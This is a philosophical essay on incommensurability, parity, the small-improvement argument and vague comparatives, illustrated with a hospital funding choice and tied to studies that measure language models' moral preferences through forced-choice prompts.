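# Parity, incommensurability and insensitivity to small improvements in the moral choices of language models

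## Options of which neither is better, and the small-improvement argument

Many philosophers of value now call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. The usual examples are careers, holidays and works of art. Moral cases, in which a person or an institution must trade one good against another of a quite different kind, matter more. If some moral options are incommensurable, a judge who decides such a case one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday has not necessarily made a mistake.

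That possibility bears on a growing body of research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model pairs of moral options and check whether its choices fit a single ranking. Often they do not. A model may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, or change its answer when the two options swap places in the question. These choices may reflect confusion, but they are a failure to follow a ranking only if one exists, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether one always does.

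### The hospital's choice

A hospital has money for one new programme and two proposals for spending it. Programme A would expand treatment at the main site and produce the greater total benefit to patients' health. Programme B would open clinics in districts where people struggle to see a doctor. Its total benefit would be smaller, but it would make access to care fairer. The hospital's board checks the figures, finds no mistakes, and concludes that neither programme is better.

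Then a supplier cuts a price, and programme A can cover a few more patients at no extra cost. This improved version, A+, is better than A because it is just as fair and does more good. But a few extra patients hardly seem enough to decide between total benefit and fair access, and the board may well judge again that neither option is better, now comparing A+ with B.

The philosopher Caspar Hare calls a small, plain improvement of this kind a *sweetening*. Someone is *insensitive to sweetening* if they have no preference between two options and still have none after one is sweetened.

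Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, gives a numerical example that closely matches the hospital case. It compares two ways of spending a health budget. One yields 30,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to a year of life in full health) and scores 0.5 on an index of how well it serves the patients in greatest need. The other yields 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. Herlitz argues that if neither is better, raising the first to 30,001 QALYs does not clearly make it better than the second.

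### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, lays out the argument that starts from judgements like these. Applied to the hospital, it runs:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

All five lines must compare the programmes in the same respect, here as uses of the hospital's money overall. Chang calls this respect the *covering consideration*. If it changed between lines, the argument would be invalid. If only total benefit counted, for example, A would be better than B. The sweetener must also be relevant to the hospital's purposes, because adding something like a free lunch for the board would not make A+ a better use of the money than A.

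The argument depends mostly on the conditional in line 4. If two things are exactly equal in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. Two sacks of exactly the same weight balance on a scale, and one more grain in either of them tips it. So if A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so the two programmes are not equal. Neither is better, so none of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

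In *Introduction*, the essay that opens a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang used the name Trichotomy Thesis (*Trichotomy* for short) for the view that, of any two comparable options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. The same kind of claim seems undeniable for some properties. Andersson and Herlitz observe in *Value Incommensurability* that, of any two things that have a length, either one is longer or they are equally long, and weight and age work the same way. The small-improvement argument challenges the assumption that goodness works like length.

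A defender of trichotomy can accept the logic but deny that the board has judged correctly. Perhaps one programme is better, or perhaps they tie and the few extra patients do make the difference. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, gives a reason to doubt both replies. To illustrate it, we can order versions of programme A by total benefit, from one that treats almost nobody to one that transforms the health of the whole region. B is better than the versions at the bottom and worse than those at the top, unless fairness or benefit takes absolute priority over the other. If trichotomy is true, the switch comes at a single point, with at most one exact tie, so a difference of a patient or two determines which programme is better. The same would have to hold for the other goods that hospitals trade off. Some exact number of cured headaches would be as good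 as one saved life, and adding one dollar to the side of the headaches would make them the better option.

A more sophisticated formula for weighing benefit against need does not remove the difficulty. In his earlier paper, Herlitz imagines the best possible formula, which he calls PERFECT, and supposes that it ranks two plans for spending $1 billion as equal. One plan produces more health, and the other meets more of the pressing needs. A small miscalculation is then discovered, and the first plan would also pay for a training device for Dennis, who has some risk of becoming nearsighted. If the plans had truly been equal, the device would be enough to make the first plan better, and the choice between more health and more needs met would now be easy.

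That is hard to believe, but this doesn't prove it false. Philosophers dispute what the argument shows: that the options can't be compared, that a fourth relation holds between them besides better, worse and equal, that the dividing line exists but is unknown or vague, or that more than one ranking is permissible.

### Where the pattern looks intransitive

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Heavier than" is one example. "Next door to" is not transitive, because house number 3 is next door to number 5, and number 5 to number 7, but number 3 is not next door to number 7.

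In the hospital case, "neither is better" holds between A and B and between B and A+, but not between A and A+, because A+ is better than A. The relation is not transitive, just as "next door to" is not. This is easy to mistake for a more serious problem, a cycle in "better than".

| Pair | Hospital case | A cycle in "better than" |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ is better | A+ is better |
| A and B | neither is better | A is better |
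| B and A+ | neither is better | B is better |

A cycle needs three verdicts of "better", in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The hospital case contains only one such verdict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) gives an example of a cycle. A model choosing among military targets judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tanks, that destroying the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making civilians watch. Numbers assigned to the three options cannot represent these judgements as degrees of wrongness, because each number would have to be larger than itself.

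The small-improvement argument doesn't show such a cycle or depend on one. For example, a rule could give each option two numbers, one for total benefit and one for meeting need, and count one option as better than another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. With Herlitz's figures, A is (30,000, 0.5), A+ is (30,001, 0.5) and B is (20,000, 0.7). The rule ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either. It can't produce a cycle, because a cycle would make an option better than itself, and one of its numbers would then have to be higher than itself. So the board's three judgements are consistent with a transitive "better than" relation.

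The argument does assume transitivity elsewhere. Line 4 depends on the principle that if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, then x is better than z. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that one can therefore assume trichotomy and reject this principle instead. Given trichotomy, A and B must be equally good, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so the principle is false, and transitivity fails instead of trichotomy. The orthodox alternative is to keep both trichotomy and transitivity and reject the board's judgements.

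Raleigh is right that the argument cannot settle the choice among these by itself. It shows that the judgements, trichotomy and transitivity cannot all be true. Giving up transitivity has a consequence in the hospital case that is hard to accept. If A and B are exactly equal and A+ is not better than B, then A+ must be either exactly as good as B or worse than it, even though A+ is better than A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, allow an option's value to depend on the options it is compared with, which makes such verdicts less strange. Raleigh is weakly inclined to keep transitivity, and the usual form of the argument keeps it too.

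### Several values without a common unit

The hospital case relies on the idea that benefit and fairness both count and that neither is a form of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines moral *value pluralism* as the view that there are many different moral values. Health care provides examples that support this view. Suppose, following Herlitz, that one policy cures ten people of cancer, giving each thirty more years in perfect health, a total of 300 QALYs. Another gives myopia training devices to 11,000 people, who between them live 33,000 years at a level of health 0.01 higher, a total of 330 QALYs. A planner who cared only about the total would buy the devices. Almost anyone who objects to that choice thinks something besides the total matters.

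Many pluralists add that their values have no common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example that nobody can say fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure. She would reserve the word "incommensurable" for this lack of a unit, whereas Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* did much to start the modern debate, used it interchangeably with "incomparable". The word's meaning therefore varies between authors. The broad sense given at the start does not specify why neither option is better or why they are not equal.

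Options that serve different values are not always incommensurable, because they can sometimes be ranked without a common unit. Suppose that B's only contribution to fairness were to take five minutes off one district's bus ride to the clinic, while A would save a thousand lives. A would plainly be better, even without a conversion rate between lives and fairness. *Hard Choices* makes the same point with a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, which share no unit of well-being although the achievement obviously contributes more. The toy rule with two numbers therefore ranks too few options to be a serious theory of when one option is better than another, since it would not rank a thousand lives above a slightly shorter bus ride.

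Hard cases seem to arise when several values are at stake and the options are roughly balanced. Elizabeth Anderson gives more exact conditions, which Herlitz applies to health policy. Two options may be incommensurable when they meet a standard in very different ways, there is no gross difference in how well each does in its own way, and neither way is categorically superior. The hospital's programmes meet these conditions, but the thousand lives and the bus ride fail the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, more than one value is not strictly required, since even a single value such as pleasure might come in different qualities that resist comparison.

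### Betterness, preference and choice

The argument so far has been about *betterness*, a relation between the programmes themselves. A *preference* is a state of whoever is choosing. The chair of the board may prefer B because she grew up in one of the districts it would serve, but her preference does not make B better. A *choice* is behaviour. The board has to fund something, and if it has no preference it may toss a coin or take the proposal listed first. Selecting an option without preferring it is called *picking*, and to an observer it looks the same as choosing on the merits.

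The small-improvement argument was first made about preferences. In 1954 Leonard Savage used a small bonus to tell preference from indifference. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who seemed indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She preferred $1,500 to $1,000 but still did not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. Raz's well-known case of a person who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist concerns the value of the options instead.

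The counterpart of trichotomy for preferences is *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Indifference here is an exact tie in the agent's attitudes, so any sweetening should break it. A lack of preference that survives sweetening is a *preferential gap*, and an agent who has one violates completeness. People appear to make such judgements. Raleigh reports an experiment by Messerli and Reuter in which a significant majority gave responses that appeared to conflict with transitivity, if every lack of preference is read as indifference. This is evidence about what people prefer or judge, so someone who thinks every pair of options has a true ranking can accept it and say that the majority is wrong.

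Economists commonly use "preference" to mean only what someone chooses. Others use it to mean what someone would choose, and others a mental state that explains the choice. One psychology paper that Raleigh cites found 30 definitions. If preference is just choice, a board that funds B after a coin toss has preferred B, and preferential gaps become very hard to observe.

### Putting the comparison to a language model

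Researchers usually begin studying a language model by looking at its choices. A model takes in text and computes a probability for every *token* (a word, part of a word or single character) that might come next. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The usual method is *forced choice*, in which the model must answer "A" or "B" and cannot answer "neither is better". *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes two states of the world and asks the model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each breaching a different principle such as loyalty or fairness, with the instruction "Choose the situation you think is morally worse." The model had to reply with 1 or 2. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and six sets of descriptions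 at different levels of severity bring the total to 126. Models often favour an option because of its position, so every pair appeared in both orders.

The result is a *choice probability*, the probability that a model selects A when offered A and B. There are two ways to get it. Wasson and colleagues read it directly from the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as the first word of its answer, rescaled to sum to one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked the same question many times and counted the answers. In one of their tasks, a runaway car must hit one of two people, drawn from 50 types of pedestrian, and the model must name the one to sacrifice. They used four wordings and both orders for every pair. They use "preference" to mean only that the model behaves as though it had an ordering.

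The three studies ask models slightly different questions. Wasson and colleagues ask which option is worse, *Utility Engineering* asks which option the model prefers, and Chawla and colleagues ask the model to decide what should happen. The data in all three are choices, so any claim about the model's values is an inference from those choices.

Forced choice also discards some of the answers that matter most here. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations or say they are picking at random, but their procedure discards any reply that does not select one of the two labels. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, Google's Gemini sometimes assigned probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074 per cent. We can infer little from this low figure because the prompt had already ruled those answers out.

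Suppose a model faces the hospital's choice in this format and selects A with probability 0.5. It may have no ranking of the two programmes and be choosing arbitrarily. It may treat them as exactly equal, in which case it should favour A+ over B once A+ replaces A. Or it may always select whichever programme comes first in the prompt, in which case averaging the results from the two orders also gives 0.5.

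## Incomparability and parity: the views that trichotomy is false

Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both accept the small-improvement argument, so they agree that neither of the hospital's programmes is better and that the two are not equally good. Raz thinks the programmes are *incomparable*, meaning that no positive comparison holds between them. Chang thinks they are *on a par*, which she considers a fourth way for two options to compare, besides better, worse and equally good.

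Strictly, only Chang's view contradicts trichotomy, because trichotomy is a claim about comparable options. Raz can accept it and say that it doesn't apply to the two programmes. He rejects the stronger claim that, for any two options a person might face, either one is better or they are equally good.

### Raz: eligible options and the will

In Raz's example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist finds neither better, but Raz thinks she can still choose rationally. As Chang describes his view, her reasons narrow her options to a set of *rationally eligible* careers, and her will selects among them. By "will" Raz means only the ability to choose and to act intentionally. She has enough reason to take any of the eligible careers, but no more reason to take one than another.

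Her position differs from that of someone facing a tie. If the careers were the same in everything that matters, she could stop caring which one she got. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, quotes Raz's remark that incomparability marks "the inability of reason to guide our action, not the insignificance of our choice".

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, reconstructs an argument for this view from what Raz calls the Basic Belief. Raz thinks that people usually have several eligible options, meaning options they could reasonably take or pass up. If one option were best, they should take it, and exact ties are too rare to explain why several are eligible. Raz infers that the options must usually be incomparable, and that incomparable options are eligible. Chang also accepts the Basic Belief, but replies that it doesn't favour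 Raz, because several options may often be eligible because they compare in some fourth way, which the argument leaves out.

Chang also doubts that Raz can explain how anyone justifies a choice between incomparable options. He says that someone choosing between a banana and a pear who wants the banana would be irrational to take the pear. But Raz has argued that wanting something is never a reason to have it. If the person's reason is instead the creaminess that makes them want the banana, they already took it into account when they found the fruits incomparable, and are now counting it twice. Raz may mean that wanting the banana is like intending to take it, so that switching to the pear for no reason would be irrational, just as it is irrational to drop any plan for no reason. Chang thinks this is probably his view, but it still doesn't explain why incomparable options are eligible to begin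 with.

Chang suspects that Raz treats practical reason like the law, under which brushing your teeth is legal simply because no law forbids it. The law can work this way because it covers only some of what people do, but Chang argues that practical reason covers every intentional action. So justifying a choice takes more than the absence of a rule against it. If two options were incomparable, she thinks, a person could only *plump* for one, selecting it for no reason and outside the exercise of her rational agency. That is a strange description of how people choose careers, since someone who becomes a lawyer can usually explain why, for instance that she needed financial security.

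Raz has a fair answer to this last point. The lawyer's need for security is a reason to choose law whether or not the careers are comparable. Raz acknowledges that she has no reason that outweighs the case for music.

### What parity is supposed to be

Chang distinguishes positive claims about how two things relate from negative ones. "Better than" describes how two options compare, whereas "not better than" only rules out one relation, just as "not red" rules out a colour without saying which colour something is. Two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, which leaves open how many such relations there are. Chang imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and treat every tie as a failure of comparison. They have overlooked equality, and she thinks defenders of trichotomy have similarly overlooked parity.

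Chang argues that values, unlike length and weight, have qualities as well as quantities. For example, lemon sorbet is delicious in a tart, refreshing way, and apple pie in a sweet, comforting way. *Hard Choices* sorts comparisons by whether the difference in value between the options favours one of them and whether the size of that difference is zero.

| How the options relate | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of the difference |
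|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | more than zero |
| Equally good | no | zero |
| On a par | no | more than zero |
| Incomparable | there is no difference in value to describe | none, not even zero |

Chang argues that a difference can have some size and favour neither option, which may seem odd. Her example starts by comparing the sorbet with itself, where the difference in tastiness is zero. She argues that the difference between the sorbet and the pie isn't zero, because they taste good in such different ways, but that it favours neither of them.

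Chang holds that two options are on a par if they are in the same neighbourhood of overall value and very different in kind. A thimbleful of sorbet and a generous slice of pie are not in the same neighbourhood, because the pie is better. Two student essays may meet both conditions if each deserves a B, one for being original but poorly developed and the other for being solid but unoriginal. Chang admits that the conditions are imprecise and that people can dispute where a neighbourhood ends. She also takes "same neighbourhood" to mean that the options differ in value but the difference favours neither, so anyone who thinks them incomparable will deny that they share a neighbourhood. The conditions therefore explain what parity would be, but she needs a separate argument that it exists.

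Parity also differs logically from the other relations. It is symmetric, so if the pie is on a par with the sorbet, the sorbet is on a par with the pie. Nothing is on a par with itself, although everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity is also not transitive, since in the hospital case A+ and A would each be on a par with B, yet A+ is better than A. More surprisingly, it follows that two careers could be on a par in every respect except salary, and the better-paid one might still not be better overall.

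Derek Parfit had a similar idea, which he called *imprecise comparability*. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang interprets Parfit as denying only that differences in value can always be measured in units, while accepting that better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. Defenders of parity deny both claims.

Joshua Gert proposed modelling parity by giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single value, with one option better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) shows that this rule fails to capture insensitivity to sweetening. Suppose A's range is 4 to 8 and B's is 3 to 7. The ranges overlap, so neither option is better. For A+, a slightly improved version of A, to be better than A, its whole range must lie above 8. It then also lies above B's range,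 so sweetening A would always make it better than B.

Chang proves that, given some natural assumptions, only one rule using ranges allows for parity. On that rule, two options are on a par when one range lies strictly inside the other, and one is better when neither end of its range is lower than the other's and the ranges aren't identical. She doubts this rule too, because apple, orange and pineapple juice might all be on a par in taste, while a blend of any two is better than either of its ingredients but not better than the remaining juice. Three nested ranges can't reproduce that. If they are 0 to 10, 2 to 8 and 4 to 6, a blend better than both the widest and the narrowest must start at 4 or higher and end at 10 or higher, so it is also better than 2 to 8. If the juice example is possible, ranges can't represent parity. Chang adds that the same problem arguably arises for incomparability.

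### The chaining argument

Chang's best-known argument for parity compares Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. It also uses an invented artist called Talentlessi, who is very bad. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument's premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is much more creative.
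3. A chain of possible artists leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the one before by a small improvement in a single respect, such as technical skill.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one artist in the chain, he is comparable with the next.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, a fourth one does.

Somewhere along the chain, Mozart stops being better than the improved artist. The argument allows for this, but premise 4 rules out that a small improvement could make the two incomparable. Chang calls this premise the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, shortened to "the small-difference principle" in the rest of this section.

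She defends it mostly by appeal to intuition. A slight improvement in one respect doesn't seem enough to make two comparable things incomparable. Boot reports two exceptions from her 2001 book, one for changes that aren't real improvements, since there can be too much of a good thing, and one for changes that introduce a value the earlier artist lacked.

Even without the chain, the comparison with Talentlessi shows that a difference in kind isn't enough on its own to prevent comparison. Talentlessi has the same sorts of creative merit as Michelangelo, only in a very poor form, and Mozart is clearly better than Talentlessi. So a composer and a painter can't be incomparable just because music and painting are so different, as some philosophers have thought. The chain is still needed to show that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo in particular.

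### Whether the chain is a sorites

Premise 4 resembles a step in a well-known bad argument: a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes the difference between not being rich and being rich, so a person with £1 million is not rich. This argument is a *sorites*, and it fails because "rich" is vague. The same form of argument works in mathematical proofs by induction, where the terms are exact. Elson asks whether "comparable with Mozart" is more like "rich" or more like the terms in a proof.

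Chang anticipated the objection that the chain exploits vagueness. She replied that Mozart and Michelangelo would then be a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative", and she argues separately that they are not. Elson accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that the boundary between comparable and incomparable artists could still be vague, even if Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi is definitely comparable with him. Each step in the chain would then seem to make no difference to comparability, but enough steps would still lead from comparability to incomparability. This would also explain why the small-difference principle is so attractive, since the thought that one pound can't make anyone rich is attractive for the same reason.

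If the boundary is sharp instead, there is one exact improvement at which Mozart stops being comparable with the artists in the chain, and the argument is not a sorites. But the small-difference principle rules out any such improvement, so a believer in a sharp boundary has no reason to grant it. Chang would have to establish the principle first, and the rest of the chain would then add nothing against this opponent. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also argues that the principle begs the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability anywhere. The reason is that we can build a similar chain for almost any two options, by imagining one of them so bad that the other is clearly better and then improving it step by step.

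Elson acknowledges that he hasn't proved that the chaining argument is a sorites, or that parity doesn't exist. We know the argument about money is bad because we know that a millionaire is rich, but we can't assume in the same way that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. I still think his objection to the chaining argument succeeds, because that argument was meant to persuade people who believe in incomparability, and they have a good explanation of why its main premise only seems true.

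### What changes along the chain

Boot goes further and identifies changes along the chain that could matter. He uses one of Chang's examples, in which two careers are scored for salary and for how pleasant the working environment is. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. The chain starts from career C, which scores 1 and 5, and raises its salary until it matches A.

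C starts out worse than B in both salary and environment, so a chooser can see that B is better without weighing one against the other. She doesn't have to weigh them until C's salary passes 5. After that, C pays more but B has the nicer environment. People who believe in incomparability doubt that she can always weigh the two, and the easy comparison at the start of the chain gives them no reason to change their minds.

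Chang had already answered a similar objection from an anonymous referee by limiting the principle to pairs that involve a trade-off from the start. The chain must then begin with a career that pays better than B but is still clearly worse. Boot doubts that Chang can find such a career. If the extra pay is a few cents, B is clearly better, but only because a sensible person ignores a few cents. If the extra pay is significant, taking the job for the money may be reasonable, and then B isn't clearly better.

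But B's environment might be so much nicer that taking the better-paid job would be irrational. Boot replies that something still changes before the chain reaches A, because by then either choice is reasonable. When either choice is reasonable but the options are not equally good, Raz and others see a sign of incomparability. Chang can't dismiss that sign without assuming her conclusion.

This reply is weaker than Boot's point about the first chain, because it concedes that some real trade-offs have clear answers, such as a thousand lives against a shorter bus ride. Those cases alone don't show that people can compare more evenly matched options, which the chaining argument was supposed to establish.

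### Whether parity helps a chooser

Chang also argues for parity from the rationality of hard choices. People seem to make hard choices rationally. If rational choice requires options to be comparable, then the options in hard choices must be comparable. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, they must be on a par.

Boot answers that a chooser is in the same situation whether the options are on a par or incomparable. In both cases, neither option is worse, so she may choose either. Neither is better, so she doesn't have to choose one in particular. And they aren't equally good, so she can't say that the choice makes no difference. Boot compares calling the options "on a par" instead of "incomparable" to finding a new explanation for an untreatable disease, which doesn't cure it.

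Chang's 2005 paper distinguishes parity from both equality and incomparability by what a person may rationally choose. Suppose someone chooses B over A+, and later chooses A over B. If B is on a par with both, each choice seems permissible on its own, but she ends up with A when she could have had A+. Philosophers call such a sequence a *value pump*. It can't happen with equally good options, because any swap among them leaves her with something just as good. Chang concludes that when options are on a par, what a person may choose depends on what she has chosen before, so if she has taken B over A+, she may not then take A over B. When options are incomparable, Chang thinks there is no answer to the question of what she may rationally choose.

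But incomparable options produce the same sequence. Chang used it in 1997 to challenge people who defend choices between incomparable options. Her example was a drinker who swaps hot tea for coffee and then coffee for lukewarm tea. She acknowledges this in a footnote in the 2005 paper, and distinguishes between losses that come from permitted choices and losses that come from having no answer about what is permitted. Boot can't see what practical difference this makes, since the chooser has to avoid the loss either way. He also points out that Chang had listed incomparability two pages earlier among the cases in which either choice is permissible. Boot seems to be right about what a person may choose, so any advantage of parity must lie in what that person can do next.

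### Committing to an option

*Hard Choices* distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts outside the chooser's will, such as the pay in a legal career, from *will-based* reasons, which come from the chooser herself. Chang argues that when the given reasons are on a par, the chooser can create a new reason for one option by committing to some feature of it. A person torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and she may then have most reason, all things considered, to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons might commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake.

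Chang is thinking of commitments to a partner or a cause. Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and a person can withdraw it a moment later if she no longer stands behind it. Chang explains how an act of will could create a reason by comparing it to stipulating what a word means, where the act itself gives the word its meaning. A commitment can create reasons only within what the given reasons allow, so nobody can make cruelty reasonable by committing to it.

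A person doesn't have to use it, and may instead *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents. Chang counts drifting as rational, since it doesn't go against the given reasons, though she thinks it would be irrational to decide between the careers by tossing a coin. An observer who sees only the final choice can't tell whether someone has committed or drifted.

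Boot thinks Chang's appeal to commitment returns her to Raz's view, which also leaves the decision to the will. Chang, however, holds that the act of will changes what a person has most reason to do, while Raz denies that wanting something is ordinarily a reason for it. But before the person commits, nothing favours committing to philosophy over committing to law, so the arbitrariness Boot complains of is now in the commitment rather than the choice.

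He worries less about this in personal life, where such choices can help make someone the person she is, than in public decisions. A hospital board divided between a programme with greater total benefit and one with fairer access usually has no single will to put behind either, and the patients who lose out will want a reason that outweighs their own case. If the programmes are incomparable or on a par, the board has no such reason to give.

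## Ignorance and vagueness: the views that keep better, worse and equal

Unlike Raz and Chang, some philosophers think the hospital board has misunderstood why its choice is hard. Perhaps one programme is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the board can't tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and there is no definite answer to whether one programme is better. Both explanations use only the relations better, worse and equal.

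### A hidden answer

Some of the board's ignorance is about ordinary facts, such as how many people will use the clinics, and a better forecast might settle the ranking. But if all its forecasts are right and it still can't rank the programmes, anyone who believes there is a hidden answer must say that the board doesn't know exactly how much fairness matters relative to health, and perhaps could never know.

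This sounds less strange alongside *epistemicism*, the theory that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate. An epistemicist thinks that some exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. There could likewise be an exact number of extra patients at which programme A becomes better than B.

Chang finds this hard to believe about values. In her chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, she considers two very different careers. She asks whether there is always a precise truth, which people are "too stupid to discover", about whether one more dollar of salary makes one career better than the other.

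Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, find this no more incredible than the claim that one cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. Standard logic also leads to that claim, because if pay rises one cent at a time across a series of careers, from one that isn't good to one that is, some career must be the first good one. Such boundaries are a puzzle about vague words in general, so they aren't a special objection to trichotomy.

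### What people infer from ordinary comparisons

Dorr and his co-authors also argue that any two things that people can assess for goodness are comparable. They count options on a par as incomparable, because neither is at least as good as the other, so they are arguing against Chang as well as Raz. Their argument doesn't depend on whether ignorance or vagueness explains the hard cases.

Dorr and colleagues begin with inferences that people make without hesitation, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better". If the two papers were incomparable or on a par, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An opponent could answer that people who use "as good as" already assume that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that it should then sound odd to say "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" when nobody knows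 whether the papers are comparable, but it sounds fine.

Their other argument uses Raz's musician and lawyer. Suppose the two careers are incomparable, and remain so when the musician earns $10 more. Nothing is special about these salaries, so for any two music careers $10 apart there should be some legal career incomparable with both. We can line up music careers in $10 steps, from one that isn't good to one that is. Somewhere in the line a career that isn't good, M, comes just before a good one, M+. Let L be a legal career incomparable with both M and M+.

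The only remaining premise is that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, which Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity. If L is a good career, it is better than M, and if it isn't, M+ is better than L. In either case, L is comparable with one of them.

An opponent could say that no such L exists at the point where careers become good. But the same argument works for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so incomparability would have to be absent at each of those points too. The opponent could instead reject Strong Monotonicity, but would then have to explain why "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier than Sam" seems so plainly valid. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) responds to the arguments against incomparability that rely on this principle.

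Raz and Chang can't easily dismiss such evidence from ordinary speech, because the small-improvement argument needs "better" to be transitive, and the case for that rests on the same kind of evidence. They might reply that facts about English can't settle what a hospital should care about. The board could adopt the two-number rule from the first section, which leaves many options unranked. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can stipulate such relations, but deny that "better" refers to them. It wouldn't help the board to ask what it has more reason to do, because "more reason" is also a comparative and their argument covers it.

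### When "better" is vague

The philosopher John Broome thinks that incommensurability is just vagueness. He explains vagueness with *supervaluationism*, a standard theory on which a vague word has many acceptable *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

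In Herlitz's health budget example, A yields 30,000 QALYs and has a need score of 0.5, A+ yields one more QALY than A, and B yields 20,000 QALYs and has a need score of 0.7. Suppose, for illustration, that each sharpening of "better" equates 0.1 on the need score with a fixed number of QALYs, and that any number from 4,000 to 6,000 is acceptable.

| QALYs that 0.1 on the index is worth | A and B | A+ and B |
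|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | A is better | A+ is better |
| 5,000 | equally good | A+ is better |
| 6,000 | B is better | B is better |

At every rate, A+ is better than A, and A is either better than B, worse than B or equal to B. But the relation between A and B varies with the rate, so it is indeterminate which of the three holds.

The small-improvement argument also needs the premises that neither A nor B is better and that A+ is not better than B. The first is true only at a rate of 5,000 and the second only at 5,000.5 or above, so no rate makes both true. Dorr and colleagues suggest this diagnosis, on which none of the premises is definitely false but it is definitely false that all of them are true. The board can truthfully say that neither programme is *definitely* better and that A+ is not *definitely* better than B, which is compatible with trichotomy.

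People use "not" in this weakened way. Someone might say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, without meaning to contradict themselves. Dorr and colleagues also note that philosophers describe their supposed examples of incomparability cautiously. Derek Parfit, for example, wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two pains is worse, which is what one would expect him to write if "worse" were vague.

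Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, drew the general lesson that the argument can't establish strict incomparability, because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives can produce. Johan Gustafsson agrees that indeterminacy undermines the argument, but he takes Espinoza to rely on the mere possibility of indeterminacy and thinks that this objection fails. A critic should offer more than a possibility, because the argument is valid and resisting it requires grounds for doubting its premises in the case at hand. The table gives such grounds in the hospital case, provided that the board's difficulty really is about which rate to use.

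### The collapsing principle

Broome claims that vagueness is more than a rival explanation, and that it rules out options that are *definitely* not better, worse or equal. His original argument rests on the *collapsing principle*: if "A is better than B" is more true than "B is better than A", then A is better than B. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, discusses a version without degrees of truth: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B.

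The principle is based on an asymmetry. If it is simply false that B is better than A, but the statement that A is better than B has something in its favour, then A has a higher standing than B. Broome thought this was enough to make A better.

The series of ever better versions of programme A runs from definitely worse than B to definitely better. Suppose that a zone of versions in the middle is definitely incommensurable with B. Since "better" is vague, this zone shouldn't end at an exact number of patients. Just above it there should be borderline versions, for which it is neither true nor false that they are better than B.

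But B is definitely not better than these borderline versions, because they improve on versions that B is definitely not better than. So it is false that B is better and not false that they are better, and the principle implies that they are definitely better than B, which contradicts the assumption that they are borderline. The same reasoning rules out borderline versions just below the zone. A zone of definite incommensurability would therefore need sharp edges. Broome concludes that there is no such zone, only a single range of vagueness in which it is indeterminate whether A is better than B and also indeterminate whether B is better than A.

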